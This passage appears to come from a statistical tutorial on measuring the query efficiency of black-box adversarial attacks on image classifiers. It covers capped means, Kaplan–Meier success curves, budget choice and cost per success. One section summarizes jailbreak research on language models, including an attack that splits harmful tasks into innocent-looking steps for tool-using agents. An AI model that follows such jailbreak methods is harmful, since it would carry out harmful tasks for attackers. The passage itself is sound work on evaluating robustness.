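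The query count assigned to failed runs can change which attack has the lower mean. In the ℓ2 experiments on ResNet-50, SimBA-DCT succeeded on 87.0% of pictures and PPBA on 84.8%, but SimBA-DCT had the higher success-only mean, 604 queries against 430. With a limit of 2,000 queries, PPBA has the lower capped mean, 668 against 779. If the limit had been 10,000 and neither attack had broken any more pictures, SimBA-DCT's capped mean would have been slightly lower, 1,825 against 1,885. These figures are not predictions, since both attacks would surely have broken some more pictures with five times the queries, but they show that PPBA's lead at 2,000 queries does not guarantee a lead at 10,000.

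The ten-input example gives every query count, which allows an exact calculation. Attack A has the lower capped mean at any limit below 580 queries, and Attack B does at any limit above 580. At a limit of 250 queries, the capped mean is 170 for Attack A and 188 for Attack B.

Jailbreak comparisons also depend on this choice. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two jailbreak methods by success rate. They recommend giving every method the same number of responses, which makes a comparison fair at that number but leaves open which number to use.

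The objection is weaker if one reads the capped mean as a measure of spending. An attacker who tries each input for up to B queries really does spend B queries on each failure, unless the attack gives up early, so the capped mean is an observed average that involves no guesswork. Li and colleagues also attacked Google's image service, where PPBA succeeded on 84% of 50 pictures with a success-only mean of 314 queries. At Google's price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries, that is about 47 cents per success. If the limit there was also 2,000, the capped mean was about 584 queries, or 88 cents per picture attacked. (Dividing the total by the number of successes gives a third figure, the cost per success, which a later section takes up.)

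When some runs fail, however, the capped mean always underestimates how many queries an attack needs, because it counts each failed run as the query limit B when that run needed more. Capped means from experiments with different limits are not comparable, and a capped mean reported without its limit is close to meaningless.

### Failed runs as unfinished observations

The alternative is to record a failed run as censored, which means only that it needed more than B queries. Leaving the run out discards that information, and entering B treats a lower bound as a measurement. Computer scientists have the same problem when they time difficult calculations. *Too much information*, a study of programs that solve logical formulas, uses methods from survival analysis because waiting for every formula to be solved would have taken too long.

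The standard tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. *Survival Analysis Part I*, an introduction for medical researchers, explains that each patient contributes information for as long as they are known to be free of the event. For attacks, the event is success, and queries take the place of time.

Let R(b) be the share of inputs that remain unbroken after b queries, so that S(b) = 1 − R(b). The calculation has three steps:

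1. List, in order, the query counts at which at least one run succeeded.
2. For each of these counts, find n, the number of runs still going just before it, and d, the number that succeed at it. The share of those runs that remain unbroken is 1 − d/n.
3. Multiply these shares for all the listed counts up to b. The product is R(b).

A run that stops early counts toward n until it stops, and toward neither n nor d after that. The estimate assumes that if the run had continued, it would have fared like the runs that were still going.

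In Attack A, all runs have the same limit. Ten runs are going before the first success at 20 queries, so the first share is 9/10. The next three successes, at 30, 40 and 110 queries, give 8/9, 7/8 and 6/7. The product of these shares cancels to 6/10, so the estimated success rate is 40%, the same as a simple count gives. This cancellation happens in any experiment where runs end only by succeeding or by reaching one common limit, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate in those experiments is the ordinary success curve.

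### The capped mean as a restricted mean

Survival analysis also has an average that handles unfinished runs, called the restricted mean. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, define it as the average survival time up to a chosen cutoff t\*, which equals the area under the survival curve to that point. *Augmenting the logrank test in the design of clinical trials* gives the formula as the mean of min(T, t\*), where T is the survival time. If T is the number of queries to success and t\* is the query limit B, the restricted mean is the same as the capped mean, because each success counts as the number of queries it took and each failure counts as B.

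When all runs share a limit of B queries, counting each failure as B queries and treating failures as censored can give the same number, but the interpretation differs. If failures are treated as censored, the number is the average number of queries an input withstands out of the first B, and it does not cover what happens afterward. *An application of restricted mean survival time in a competing risks setting* points out that the full average can be estimated without extrapolation only if the survival curve falls to zero during the study. For an attack, that would mean breaking every input.

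Medical statisticians also know that the cutoff can decide a comparison. *Augmenting the logrank test in the design of clinical trials* notes that when two survival curves cross, the difference between their restricted means can change sign, as it does for Attacks A and B at 580 queries. The usual safeguard is to fix the cutoff in advance. *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials* reports that the statistics remain valid under some rules that set the cutoff from the data, but this does not justify trying several limits and publishing the one that favors a new attack.

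The two approaches do differ on the median. Lira, Antunes-Foschini and Rocha (2020), in *Survival analysis (Kaplan-Meier curves)*, define median survival as the time by which half the participants have had the event. If an attack breaks fewer than half the inputs, the data show only that the median exceeds the query limit. For NO SWITCH on DenseNet-121, the correct entry is therefore "more than 10,000." The supplement's "10,000" looks like a measurement, but it is just the limit. With a limit of 100,000 and the same successes, it would have been 100,000.

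### Survival analysis of language models

Several recent studies of language models use these methods. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) tested agents, language models that can use tools such as web search or email. In their attack, STING, one model breaks a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, and another guides the target agent through them. If the plan fails, STING tries another, up to ten plans of at most ten turns each. The researchers count the plans needed for the first success and plot the share of 176 prompts on which the attack has succeeded after each plan.

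Talokar and colleagues summarize this curve by adding up its ten values, a sum they call "Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery." A prompt that succeeds on the first plan contributes 10 to the average, one that succeeds on the tenth contributes 1, and one that never succeeds contributes 0. The result equals 11 minus the mean number of plans used, with each failure counted as 11 plans. They recommend it for comparing models that have similar final success rates but break at different speeds. However, it measures plans rather than queries, and one plan can take several times as many queries as another.

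They estimate the curve by the Kaplan–Meier method. Every failed prompt stops after ten plans, so the estimate equals the share of prompts broken so far. The same holds in two other 2026 studies if every conversation without the event ran to its limit. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) follows conversations for up to ten turns and records the first unsafe reply, while *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) follows agents for up to 20 steps and also reports a restricted mean. In such cases the Kaplan–Meier method does no harm, but it gives only an ordinary success curve.

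Survival analysis can show what affects the risk at each step, whereas a success curve shows only when models give way. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) studied nine language models that had answered a question correctly and then faced up to eight messages designed to make them change their answer. They modeled the chance of a first wrong answer at each turn and found that an abrupt change from one message to the next sharply increased that chance.

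None of these methods can show what happens beyond the limit without further assumptions. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) examines jailbreaks that make up to 100 random attempts at each harmful request. The success curves were still rising at 100 attempts, so the authors tried to extrapolate. They assumed that each request has its own fixed chance of success per attempt and that these chances follow a standard statistical distribution. Many requests had never succeeded, so they added a group whose chance was zero. The model still fitted badly, and they traced the problem to the assumed distribution.

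If a request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt, there is a 90% probability that 100 attempts will all fail. In most experiments of that length, it would look the same as a request that could never succeed.

### When runs stop at different points

The Kaplan–Meier estimate is useful when runs end after different numbers of queries for reasons other than success. For example, an experimenter may run out of money and give some inputs a lower query limit, a connection may time out, or the service may block an account.

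Suppose a researcher attacks 200 inputs, randomly assigning half a limit of 1,000 queries and the other half a limit of 10,000. The attack succeeds at the same rates as Attack B, 60% by 1,000 queries and 90% by 10,000. In the first group, 60 runs succeed and 40 stop at 1,000 queries. In the second, 60 succeed by 1,000 queries, another 30 succeed by 10,000, and 10 fail.

Counting all the unsuccessful runs as failures gives a success rate of 150/200, or 75%, which is too low because 40 of those runs were stopped early. Leaving those 40 out gives 150/160, or 94%, which is too high because it removes only inputs that had already survived 1,000 queries. The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses all 200 runs for the first stage, after which 80 remain unbroken, a fraction of 0.4. For the second stage it uses only the 40 runs that continued, of which 10 remain unbroken, a fraction of 0.25. Multiplying the two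 fractions gives 0.1, so the estimated success rate is 90%, which is correct.

The calculation works because chance decided which runs stopped early. If the researcher had looked at the model's scores after 1,000 queries and abandoned the runs that seemed hopeless, the remaining runs would not have represented the abandoned ones. Of the 80 inputs still unbroken at that point, 60 would eventually break and 20 would not. If the researcher abandoned 40 runs, including all 20 that would fail, every remaining run would succeed and the Kaplan–Meier estimate would be 100%. An attack program that stops a run when it is no longer making progress causes the same error.

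In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) designed their experiment so that this condition holds. They count how many responses a language model gives to a prompt before one is unsafe. The prompt need not be an attack, although the definition also covers jailbreaks in which each attempt builds on the last. Unsafe responses can be very rare, and a capped mean is almost the same for rare responses as for much rarer ones. With a limit of ten independent responses, the mean would be 9.9955 for a prompt with a 1 in 10,000 risk per response and 9.99996 for one with a 1 in a million risk.

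Davidov and colleagues predict for each prompt a number of responses that the model can probably give without an unsafe one, rather than an average. The prediction should hold for 90% of prompts. They check and adjust it by testing prompts on a limited budget. A forecast based on the prompt's wording sets the number of responses to test, and a random draw with a known probability decides whether to test the prompt at all. They then give more weight to tested prompts that had a small chance of selection, so that these represent similar prompts that were not selected.

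The budget may depend on the prompt, but the researchers must fix it before they see any responses. Changing it based on the responses would make the stopping point depend on the outcome and invalidate the guarantee. They tested the method on a small Llama model with 99,442 sentences. They used the first half of each sentence as a prompt and a classifier to detect toxic completions. Their predictions held for close to 90% of prompts at every budget. A simpler scheme that set budgets at random, without regard to the prompt, gave unreliable predictions when the budget was small.

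Many experiments lose runs unexpectedly. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) sent 73 jailbreak prompts to each of several small models. On Gemma 3 1B, 20 prompts timed out and 49 of the other 53 succeeded. The success rate is 92% if the timeouts are excluded, 67% if they are counted as failures, and 95% if they are counted as successes. Kaplan–Meier cannot narrow this range, because a prompt that times out before any reply provides no information. It is also unsafe to assume that the missing prompts resemble the rest, because some long, complex prompts had timed out in preliminary tests.

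The attacker can also stop. In *ADVERSA* (2026), one language model tried to jailbreak three others, in five conversations each, but sometimes refused to write the attack. It lost 3 of its 10 possible turns against Gemini 3.1 Pro this way, and *ADVERSA* acknowledges that Gemini's measured resistance is partly due to the attacker's failure. If the attacking model tends to refuse the most harmful requests, the lost turns are probably not a random sample either.

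How to count a run that ends in a blocked account depends on what the experiment measures. If the question is how well the underlying model resists attack, and the service blocks accounts based only on the number of queries, the run is censored, and its outcome can be estimated from runs that were not blocked. If the service blocks accounts because their requests look dangerous, that estimate is unreliable, since the blocked requests may also be the ones the model is most likely to refuse. If the question is how secure the whole service is, the block is part of the defense, and a blocked run is a failed attack unless the attacker can open another account.

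## Success rate at a fixed budget and the full curve

An experimenter can avoid averages by fixing a query budget for each input and measuring the share of inputs the attack breaks within it. In the ten-input example, with a budget of 1,000 queries, Attack A breaks 40% of the inputs and Attack B breaks 60%.

The success rate at a fixed budget keeps every attacked input in the denominator, so an attack cannot improve its figure by failing on the hard ones. A failed run counts as a failure at that budget, so it doesn't need to be assigned a query count. Readers can also choose the budget that matches a real attacker. Google's service once charged $1.50 per 1,000 images. At that price, an attacker willing to spend $3 on a picture can make 2,000 queries, and the relevant figure is S(2,000). If a service blocks accounts after 500 queries, its operator needs S(500).

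A single success rate does not show how quickly an attack succeeds within the budget. An attack that breaks every input in 10 queries and one that takes 9,990 both have a 100% success rate at a budget of 10,000. Plotting the success rate at every budget shows the difference.

### Reading the success curve

The success curve is a cumulative distribution over all attacked inputs. Let T be the number of queries the attack needs on an input drawn at random from the test set, with T infinite if the attack would never succeed. Then S(b) is the probability that T is at most b. Unlike most cumulative distributions, it can level off below 100%.

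Reading up from a budget to the curve gives the success rate, and reading across from a success rate p gives a quantile, the smallest budget at which the attack has broken a share p of the inputs. Attack B reaches 50% at 400 queries and 90% at 6,000. Its curve is flat between 400 and 800 queries, and its capped median of 600 is the midpoint of that range. Attack A does not reach 50% within 10,000 queries, so its 50% quantile is "more than 10,000."

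The success-only averages come from the same curve divided by its final height, S(B). This makes every attack's curve end at 100%, which hides how many inputs the attack failed on. Readers can still recover one point on each original curve, because an attack has reached half its final success rate at its success-only median. For the ℓ2 attacks on the Inception v3 classifier in *Square Attack*, these points show that Square Attack had broken 46% of the images by 385 queries, Bandits 45% by 660, and SimBA-DCT 32% by 564.

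Plots of this kind are older than black-box attacks. In 2009, Jorge Moré and Stefan Wild proposed the "data profile" for comparing methods of derivative-free optimization, which minimize a function without access to its slope, as score-based attacks do. A data profile shows the share of test problems that a method has solved, to a stated accuracy, after a given number of function evaluations. Moré and Wild divided each evaluation count by the number of variables plus one so that problems of different sizes could share a plot. When all images are the same size, this division only rescales the horizontal axis.

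### How 10,000 queries became the usual limit

*Prior Convictions*, the paper that introduced Bandits, stopped its runs at 10,000 queries, and much of the later literature kept that limit. Moon and colleagues used it for untargeted attacks on ImageNet, and so did the experiments on SWITCH. *Square Attack* cites the Bandits paper for its "standard setup." At Google's old price, using all 10,000 queries on one picture cost $15.

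Researchers have raised the limit for harder tasks. Moon and colleagues allowed 20,000 queries against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier and 100,000 for targeted attacks on ImageNet. For targeted attacks, *Square Attack* allows 100,000 under the ℓ∞ limit and 60,000 under the ℓ2 limit. Li and colleagues set a lower limit of 2,000 for PPBA.

These differences are easy to lose when results move from one paper to another. Mahmood and Rathbun define success by up to three conditions: the label is wrong, the attack stayed within a query limit, and the change is within ε. They then list which conditions each paper applied, so that readers can see which success rates are comparable. But their list marks both PPBA and Square Attack as having no query limit. For ℓ2 attacks on ResNet-50 with ε at 5, their table gives PPBA a success rate of 84.8% and 668 queries on average, and Square Attack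 99.3% and 616, with the same code for the conditions of success. PPBA had 2,000 queries per picture and Square Attack had 10,000. The averages do not match either, since 668 is a capped mean and 616 a success-only mean. (PPBA's success-only mean was 430.)

In *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters*, Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues (2025) trained a program to choose which small patches of a picture to distort. They report that it fooled ResNet-50 on all 1,000 test pictures with an average of 178 queries. They stress that it had a limit of 3,500 queries, while its competitors had 10,000.

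The new attack broke every input within 3,500 queries, so its success rate and mean would be the same at any higher limit. Stopping the rivals at 3,500 would lower their success rates and also their success-only means, because their longest successful runs would drop out. A fair comparison needs the rivals' success rates at 3,500 queries, which their curves would show.

Other features of the comparison matter more than the limit. The SimBA-DCT row gives 1,665 queries and 98.6% success, but Guo and colleagues reported those figures for plain SimBA, in runs of up to 20,000 queries. The Square Attack row gives 401 queries, which that attack's own paper reports only for a deliberately weakened variant. For the attack itself, the paper reports 73 on ResNet-50 under the ℓ∞ limit and 616 under the ℓ2 limit.

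The average of 178 queries probably also leaves out some calls to the target model. Before each step, Sarkar and colleagues' program tests how sensitive the model's score is to a distortion in each patch. A 224-by-224-pixel picture contains 12,544 patches of 2 by 2 pixels. If each test takes one call, a single step uses more than three times the limit, and the average cannot include those calls. The paper describes the tests as fast and inexpensive on a graphics processor, which is true for someone who runs the model but not for an attacker who pays for each answer.

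### Why one budget is not enough

In the ten-input example, the choice of budget decides which attack looks better.

| Budget | Attack A | Attack B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 30% | 10% |
| 100 | 30% | 30% |
| 150 | 40% | 30% |
| 250 | 40% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 90% |

With 50 queries, Attack A breaks three inputs and Attack B one. With 10,000, Attack A breaks four and Attack B nine. Attack B is ahead from 400 queries on.

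The success curves of SimBA and SimBA-DCT cross in the same way in the plots of Guo and colleagues. SimBA-DCT changes only broad patterns, and its curve rises faster but ends lower. It rises faster because a change to a broad pattern is more likely to help. When Guo and colleagues sampled random directions, adding or subtracting the pattern lowered the correct label's score for 98% of the broad patterns but only 73% of the single-pixel changes. The curve ends lower because on some images no combination of broad patterns seems to be enough. SimBA-DCT is therefore the better choice for an attacker with a few thousand queries, and SimBA for one who must eventually break every image.

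The success rate at a generous budget can also hide large differences in speed. In the ℓ∞ attacks on ResNet-50 in *Square Attack*, all five methods broke at least 98.6% of the images within 10,000 queries, but their success-only means ranged from 73 queries for Square Attack to 727 for Bandits. Square Attack broke every image, so its low mean is not the result of leaving out failed runs. Zheng and colleagues plotted success against queries for untargeted score-based attacks on ResNet-50, and almost all the methods reached a high success rate, but at very different speeds. The curve for one of them, AdvFlow, stays low over many queries and then rises almost vertically, so a small change in budget could turn it from one of the worst attacks into one of the best.

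*Square Attack* therefore shows two ranges, the first 200 queries and the full 10,000. Under the ℓ∞ limit, Square Attack leads in both. Within the first 200 queries, it leads BayesAttack, a rival designed for small budgets, by about 20 percentage points. On Inception v3, its lead over every other method is widest between 100 and 1,000 queries, at more than 10 points. A 200-query plot would cut off most of that range, and a single figure at 10,000 would miss it entirely. But the curves do not all cover the same images. Rival researchers supplied three of them, measured on samples of 500 or 10,000 images.

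In the ℓ2 plots, by contrast, Square Attack and Bandits keep breaking more images throughout the run, but SimBA's curve stops rising partway. *Square Attack* attributes this plateau to SimBA's steps, each of which is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. SimBA can therefore never undo a bad step, and every step takes the image farther from the original. Once the distance reaches ε, SimBA can't take another step without exceeding the limit.

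The step length determines where the plateau begins. The distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so at 0.2 per step, SimBA reaches the limit of 5 after 625 steps. Guo and colleagues found that SimBA uses 1.4 to 1.5 queries per step on average, so it should reach the limit after roughly 900 queries and gain nothing from the remaining 9,000 or so. The plateau also helps to explain SimBA-DCT's low success-only mean of 651 queries on Inception v3, because an attack that cannot succeed late will have a low average over its successes.

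This plateau is partly a matter of settings, since an attack tuned for a short run will look poor in a long one. Halving SimBA's step length would allow four times as many steps within the same ε. For the targeted ℓ2 test, which had a limit of 60,000 queries, *Square Attack* reports searching for a better step length and choosing 0.03, which allows about 27,800 steps. SimBA-DCT then failed on 25.5% of images and Square Attack on 33.5%, the reverse of their order in the untargeted test. The two tests differ in more than step length, so this doesn't prove that a shorter step would have removed the plateau in the untargeted one.

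Square Attack's behavior also depends on its budget. It begins with large squares and, when the limit is 10,000 iterations, halves the share of pixels it changes after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations. This schedule is rescaled for other limits, so with a limit of 1,000 the last halving would come at 800. Reading S(1,000) from a 10,000-query run therefore describes an attack whose schedule was set for a run ten times as long. The same attack set up for 1,000 queries might do better. A success curve from one long run is exact for an attack that behaves the same at every limit, such as SimBA with a fixed step. If the attack's schedule depends on the limit, it is better to do a separate run for each important budget.

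### Choosing the budget after seeing the results

When two success curves cross, researchers can choose a budget that favors their own attack. Attack A's inventor could report results at 50 queries and claim three times as many successes as Attack B, while Attack B's inventor could report results at 10,000 queries and claim more than twice as many as Attack A. Both claims would be true, but a reader who saw only one could not infer the other. Rankings in published jailbreak comparisons can also reverse when the budget changes.

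Researchers can prevent this by naming the budgets before the experiment and giving a reason for them, such as a price or a rate limit. They can also publish the whole curve, which lets readers choose the budget. If one attack's curve lies above the other's at every budget up to the limit, no choice of budget within that range changes the ranking.

Perturbation limits raise the same problem. Guo and colleagues tested SimBA and LFBA, a decision-based attack, on 50 pictures, trying to remove the top three labels that Google's image service gave each one. After 5,000 queries, SimBA had succeeded on about 70% of the pictures and LFBA on 25%. But an LFBA run counted as successful only if its change to the picture was within a limit ε, which they set at the largest change in any successful SimBA run. Every SimBA success therefore met the limit automatically. This limit was more lenient to LFBA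 than SimBA's average change would have been, but it still came from the results of one of the two attacks being compared. A plot of LFBA's success rate at several values of ε would have shown whether the choice mattered.

A paper that focuses on small budgets can still show where its method loses. *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer) presents a decision-based attack for attackers with few queries, and reports that it had the highest success rate at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 queries. The paper also reports that QEBA, an earlier attack, overtakes it at around 3,750 queries and is still ahead at 10,000.

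### Decision-based attacks and the size of the change

Decision-based attacks need different treatment because they usually start with a picture that already has a wrong label. In the comparison by Guo and colleagues, Boundary Attack, one of the first attacks of this kind, has a success rate of 100%, which they point out is true by construction. The informative figures are its average of 123,407 queries and the average distance of 5.98 between the final picture and the original.

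Papers on these attacks therefore tend to fix the number of queries and report how small the change to the image has become, often as a median over the test images. In Mahmood and Rathbun's classification, HopSkipJump (HSJA in the earlier comparisons) has a query limit but no distance limit, so it cannot fail until someone sets one (ε). When *ADBA* set a distance limit, HopSkipJump failed on 87% of images. Zheng and colleagues plot success rates for score-based attacks, but for decision-based attacks they hold success at 100% and plot the average squared change against the number of queries.

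Maho and colleagues report both. For an original picture x, let d(b, x) be the smallest distance from x among the wrongly labeled pictures that the attack has found in its first b queries. This distance can only fall as b grows. Their main plot shows its mean over 350 ImageNet pictures. To turn the distances into a success curve, choose ε and count:

S(b) at limit ε = (number of inputs with d(b, x) ≤ ε) / N.

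The same runs give a different curve for each ε. The next table shows three points on the curve for ε = 5 and three on the curve for ε = 30, for attacks on the ResNet-18 classifier.

| Attack | ε = 5, 500 queries | ε = 5, 1,000 | ε = 5, 2,000 | ε = 30, 500 queries | ε = 30, 1,000 | ε = 30, 2,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HopSkipJump | 7% | 9% | 13% | 56% | 88% | 98% |
| GeoDA | 14% | 21% | 39% | 79% | 93% | 96% |
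| QEBA | 17% | 30% | 47% | 71% | 88% | 97% |
| SurFree | 23% | 31% | 50% | 90% | 96% | 99% |

After 2,000 queries, all four attacks look nearly perfect at ε = 30, but at ε = 5 HopSkipJump succeeds on 13% of the pictures and SurFree on 50%. The ranking also depends on ε. With 1,000 queries, GeoDA has a higher success rate than QEBA at ε = 30 and a lower one at ε = 5. For pictures of this size, ε = 30 corresponds to a typical change of about 20 steps on the 256-level brightness scale in every color value, and ε = 5 to about 3 steps. Mahmood and Rathbun single out SurFree for its 90% success rate with only 500 queries. That rate is for ε = 30, and it falls to 23% at ε = 5.

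The median distance gives one point on each of these curves. If the median after b queries is m, half the inputs have a distance of at most m, so the success rate at ε = m is 50%. SurFree's 50% at ε = 5 and 2,000 queries therefore means its median distance at that budget is about 5. But the median does not show whether the success rate at ε = 4 is 49% or 5%. Mahmood and Rathbun similarly object to papers that report only a median, because it does not show what share of the attacks succeed.

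A mean distance is even less informative. Distances cannot be negative, so the share of inputs farther away than ε is at most the mean divided by ε. After 10,000 queries, the mean distances were 2.09 for QEBA, 2.72 for SurFree and 4.63 for GeoDA. At ε = 5, these means imply success rates of at least 58%, 46% and 7%. The true rates may be much higher, but they cannot be calculated from the means.

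Neither average shows the results for the best and worst inputs. Maho and colleagues give the distances for three pictures: one that was easy for SurFree, one of medium difficulty and one that was hard.

| Picture | Queries | SurFree | QEBA | GeoDA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chickadee (easy) | 100 | 2.6 | 60.6 | 18.9 |
| | 500 | 1.3 | 33.7 | 9.7 |
| | 1,000 | 0.9 | 20.8 | 5.8 |
| King penguin (medium) | 100 | 14.9 | 25.2 | 15.8 |
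| | 500 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| | 1,000 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Warthog (hard) | 100 | 21.9 | 58.3 | 49.4 |
| | 500 | 18.4 | 24.3 | 31.3 |
| | 1,000 | 13.5 | 13.6 | 18.9 |

With ε = 10, SurFree breaks the chickadee within 100 queries and the penguin somewhere between 100 and 500, but does not break the warthog by 1,000. Its success rate over these three pictures is therefore one third at 100 queries and two thirds from 500 to 1,000. QEBA breaks only the penguin. After 1,000 queries, QEBA's median distance (13.6) is much larger than SurFree's (5.4) or GeoDA's (5.8), yet at ε = 5 each attack breaks exactly one picture. QEBA's median would also be the same if its distance on the chickadee were 60 instead of 20.8. The three pictures were chosen by how SurFree performed on them, so they can't be used to rank the attacks, but they show why a table of distances needs quantiles, such as the 10th and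 90th percentiles, as well as the median.

The horizontal axis must also show the number of queries. HopSkipJump, GeoDA and QEBA use many queries near the decision boundary to estimate which way to move, and the distance does not fall during this estimation. Their curves therefore have long flat stretches in the plots by Maho and colleagues. According to the same paper, the original papers' plots do not show these stretches because their horizontal axis shows iterations, and the whole estimate falls within a single iteration.

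### Sampling error

A success rate measured on a test set estimates the rate over all the inputs the attacker might choose. Its precision depends mainly on how many inputs the experimenter attacked. The table gives 95% intervals for three sample sizes, calculated by Wilson's method, a standard formula that remains reliable for success rates near 100%.

| Inputs attacked | Observed 50% | Observed 90% | Observed 100% |
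|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 37–63% | 79–96% | 93–100% |
| 100 | 40–60% | 83–94% | 96–100% |
| 1,000 | 47–53% | 88–92% | 99.6–100% |

Guo and colleagues showed with 50 pictures that SimBA beat LFBA on Google's service at their chosen ε. SimBA's success rate was 70%, with a confidence interval of 56% to 81%, and LFBA's was 25%, with an upper limit of about 40%. Fifty pictures would not be enough to separate success rates of 90% and 80%. Rankings are steadier with 1,000 images. The attacks kept their order across the five random ImageNet sets that Zheng and colleagues drew.

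These intervals apply to a budget chosen in advance. Someone who searches the whole curve for the largest difference needs a wider margin, because a chance deviation is more likely to appear somewhere on the curve than at one given budget. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a band that contains the entire true curve with at least 95% probability. For N inputs, its half-width is √(ln 40 / (2N)), which is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 inputs, 14 for 100 and 19 for 50.

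To compare two attacks, an experimenter should run both on the same N inputs and record both results for each input. Suppose the first attack alone breaks u inputs and the second alone breaks v. The success rates then differ by (u − v)/N, and inputs that both attacks break, or that neither does, don't affect the difference. If the attacks were equally strong, each of the u + v inputs would be equally likely to be broken by either one. In the ten-input example, at 10,000 queries, Attack B alone breaks five inputs and Attack A alone breaks none. With only five such inputs, equally strong attacks would produce a split this one-sided, in either direction, one time in sixteen, so the result is weak evidence of a difference.

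Published totals are not enough for this calculation. In the targeted ℓ2 test of *Square Attack*, on 200 images, Square Attack failed on 67 and Bandits on 49. If the two attacks ran on the same images and Bandits succeeded on every image that Square Attack did, then Bandits alone succeeded on 18 images and Square Attack alone on none. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 trials. If the two attacks failed on entirely different images, the split was 67 to 49, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The same two success rates are therefore consistent with a nearly certain difference between the attacks and with no clear difference. Reporting u and v alongside the success rates would resolve this, and publishing the query count for every input would let readers calculate u and v at any budget.

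SurFree's 31% and QEBA's 30% at ε = 5 and 1,000 queries should count as a tie unless the paired results show otherwise, because the difference is only about four pictures out of 350. Maho and colleagues removed one source of noise by starting every attack from the same wrongly labeled picture, so no method benefited from a luckier start.

Sampling intervals do not account for software errors. *Square Attack* reran Bandits and found that its code had selected test images without a preprocessing step the classifier needed. With the error fixed, Bandits' failure rate on VGG-16-BN at 10,000 queries was 2.0%, compared with 8.4% in the original paper. The difference is several times the sampling error for 1,000 images.

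Most of these attacks make random choices, so repeating a run on the same picture can give a different query count. *Square Attack* repeats its experiments with ten random seeds. On ResNet-50 under the ℓ2 limit, the failure rate across seeds was 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and the mean query count for successful runs was 638 with a standard deviation of 12.

The results were less steady on an adversarially trained classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Under the ℓ∞ limit, 87.0% of images survived the attack, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The success-only mean was 299 queries, with a standard deviation of 47, about a sixth of the mean. *Square Attack* suggests that a lucky start matters more against a robust model. The small number of successes probably also contributes, since at most about 130 of the 1,000 images enter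 that mean. For a model that is hard to break, the success rate at the query limit is therefore more reliable than the success-only mean.

The tiny spread in the survival rate reflects only the attack's randomness, because all ten runs used the same 1,000 images. A new sample of images could move the rate by about two points either way. A paper should state which kind of variation its error bars cover.

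Researchers should average the results over seeds. If they keep the best run for each image, they must count the queries from all the runs. In a separate MNIST experiment, *Square Attack* ran the attack 50 times on each image, with up to 20,000 queries per run, and counted the image as broken if any run succeeded, so the budget was a million queries per image.

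## Cost per success when the attacker can choose targets

An attacker usually wants a certain number of successes, such as 50 altered pictures that get past a filter. Queries spent on pictures that never get past it count too, so the natural measure for this purpose is the cost per success, which is the total number of queries divided by the number of successes.

With N inputs, a success rate of s, a success-only mean of m and a limit of B, the successful runs use N × s × m queries and the failed runs N × (1 − s) × B. Dividing their sum by the N × s successes gives

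cost per success = m + B × (1 − s) / s.

There are (1 − s)/s failures per success on average, and each failure uses B queries. The average number of queries per success, counting those spent on failures, equals the capped mean divided by the success rate s.

In the ten-input example, Attack A uses 60,200 queries for four successes, or 15,050 per success, and Attack B uses 22,080 for nine, or about 2,453 per success. For the DenseNet-121 experiment in *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, the formula gives about 29,500 queries per success for NO SWITCH and 718 for Square Attack. NO SWITCH has the lower mean query count over successful runs, but it fails nearly three times for each success.

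When success is rare, the capped mean approaches the query limit and barely differs between attacks, while the cost per success keeps rising. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) used the cost per success as their main measure and also reported the capped mean. They attacked 1,000 MNIST digits with NES and AutoZOOM, another score-based attack, allowing 4,000 queries per digit. The attacks were targeted on the ordinary classifier and untargeted on the adversarially trained one.

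| MNIST classifier | Attack | Success rate | Queries per input | Queries per success |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | AutoZOOM | 91.3% | 1,471 | 1,610 |
| | NES | 77.5% | 2,544 | 3,284 |
| Adversarially trained | AutoZOOM | 7.5% | 3,755 | 50,102 |
| | NES | 4.7% | 3,901 | 83,881 |

On the adversarially trained classifier, NES uses only 4% more queries per input than AutoZOOM but 67% more per success.

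### Expected running time

Researchers who compare black-box optimization programs have long used the same measure, called "expected running time." In *COCO*, a guide to the benchmarking platform of that name, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) trace it to a 1997 paper. They divide the total number of function evaluations (equivalent to queries) by the number of successful runs. *Switching between Numerical Black-box Optimization Algorithms with Warm-starting Policies* (2022) gives the total as the sum of min(T, B), where T is the number of evaluations a run needs and B is its budget.

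The formula above gives the average query cost of a hypothetical program that restarts after every failure until it succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the program fails (1 − p)/p times on average before its first success. The formula adds the cost of those failures to the cost of one success.

This reasoning assumes that every restart has the same chance of success. Hansen and colleagues test each program on about 15 shifted or rotated versions of a problem and treat the results as repetitions of one experiment. They warn that a version much harder than the rest will dominate the average.

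Pictures are not interchangeable in this way, so the cost per success has a narrower meaning for image attacks. If an attack fails on a picture because the picture is far from any decision boundary, starting again on the same picture will probably fail too. Attack B's 2,453 queries per success is a fair forecast for an attacker who moves on to a new picture after each failure, provided the new pictures come from the same source as the tested ones and the attacker takes them in random order. It does not estimate how many queries it would take to break the tenth input.

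### Giving up earlier

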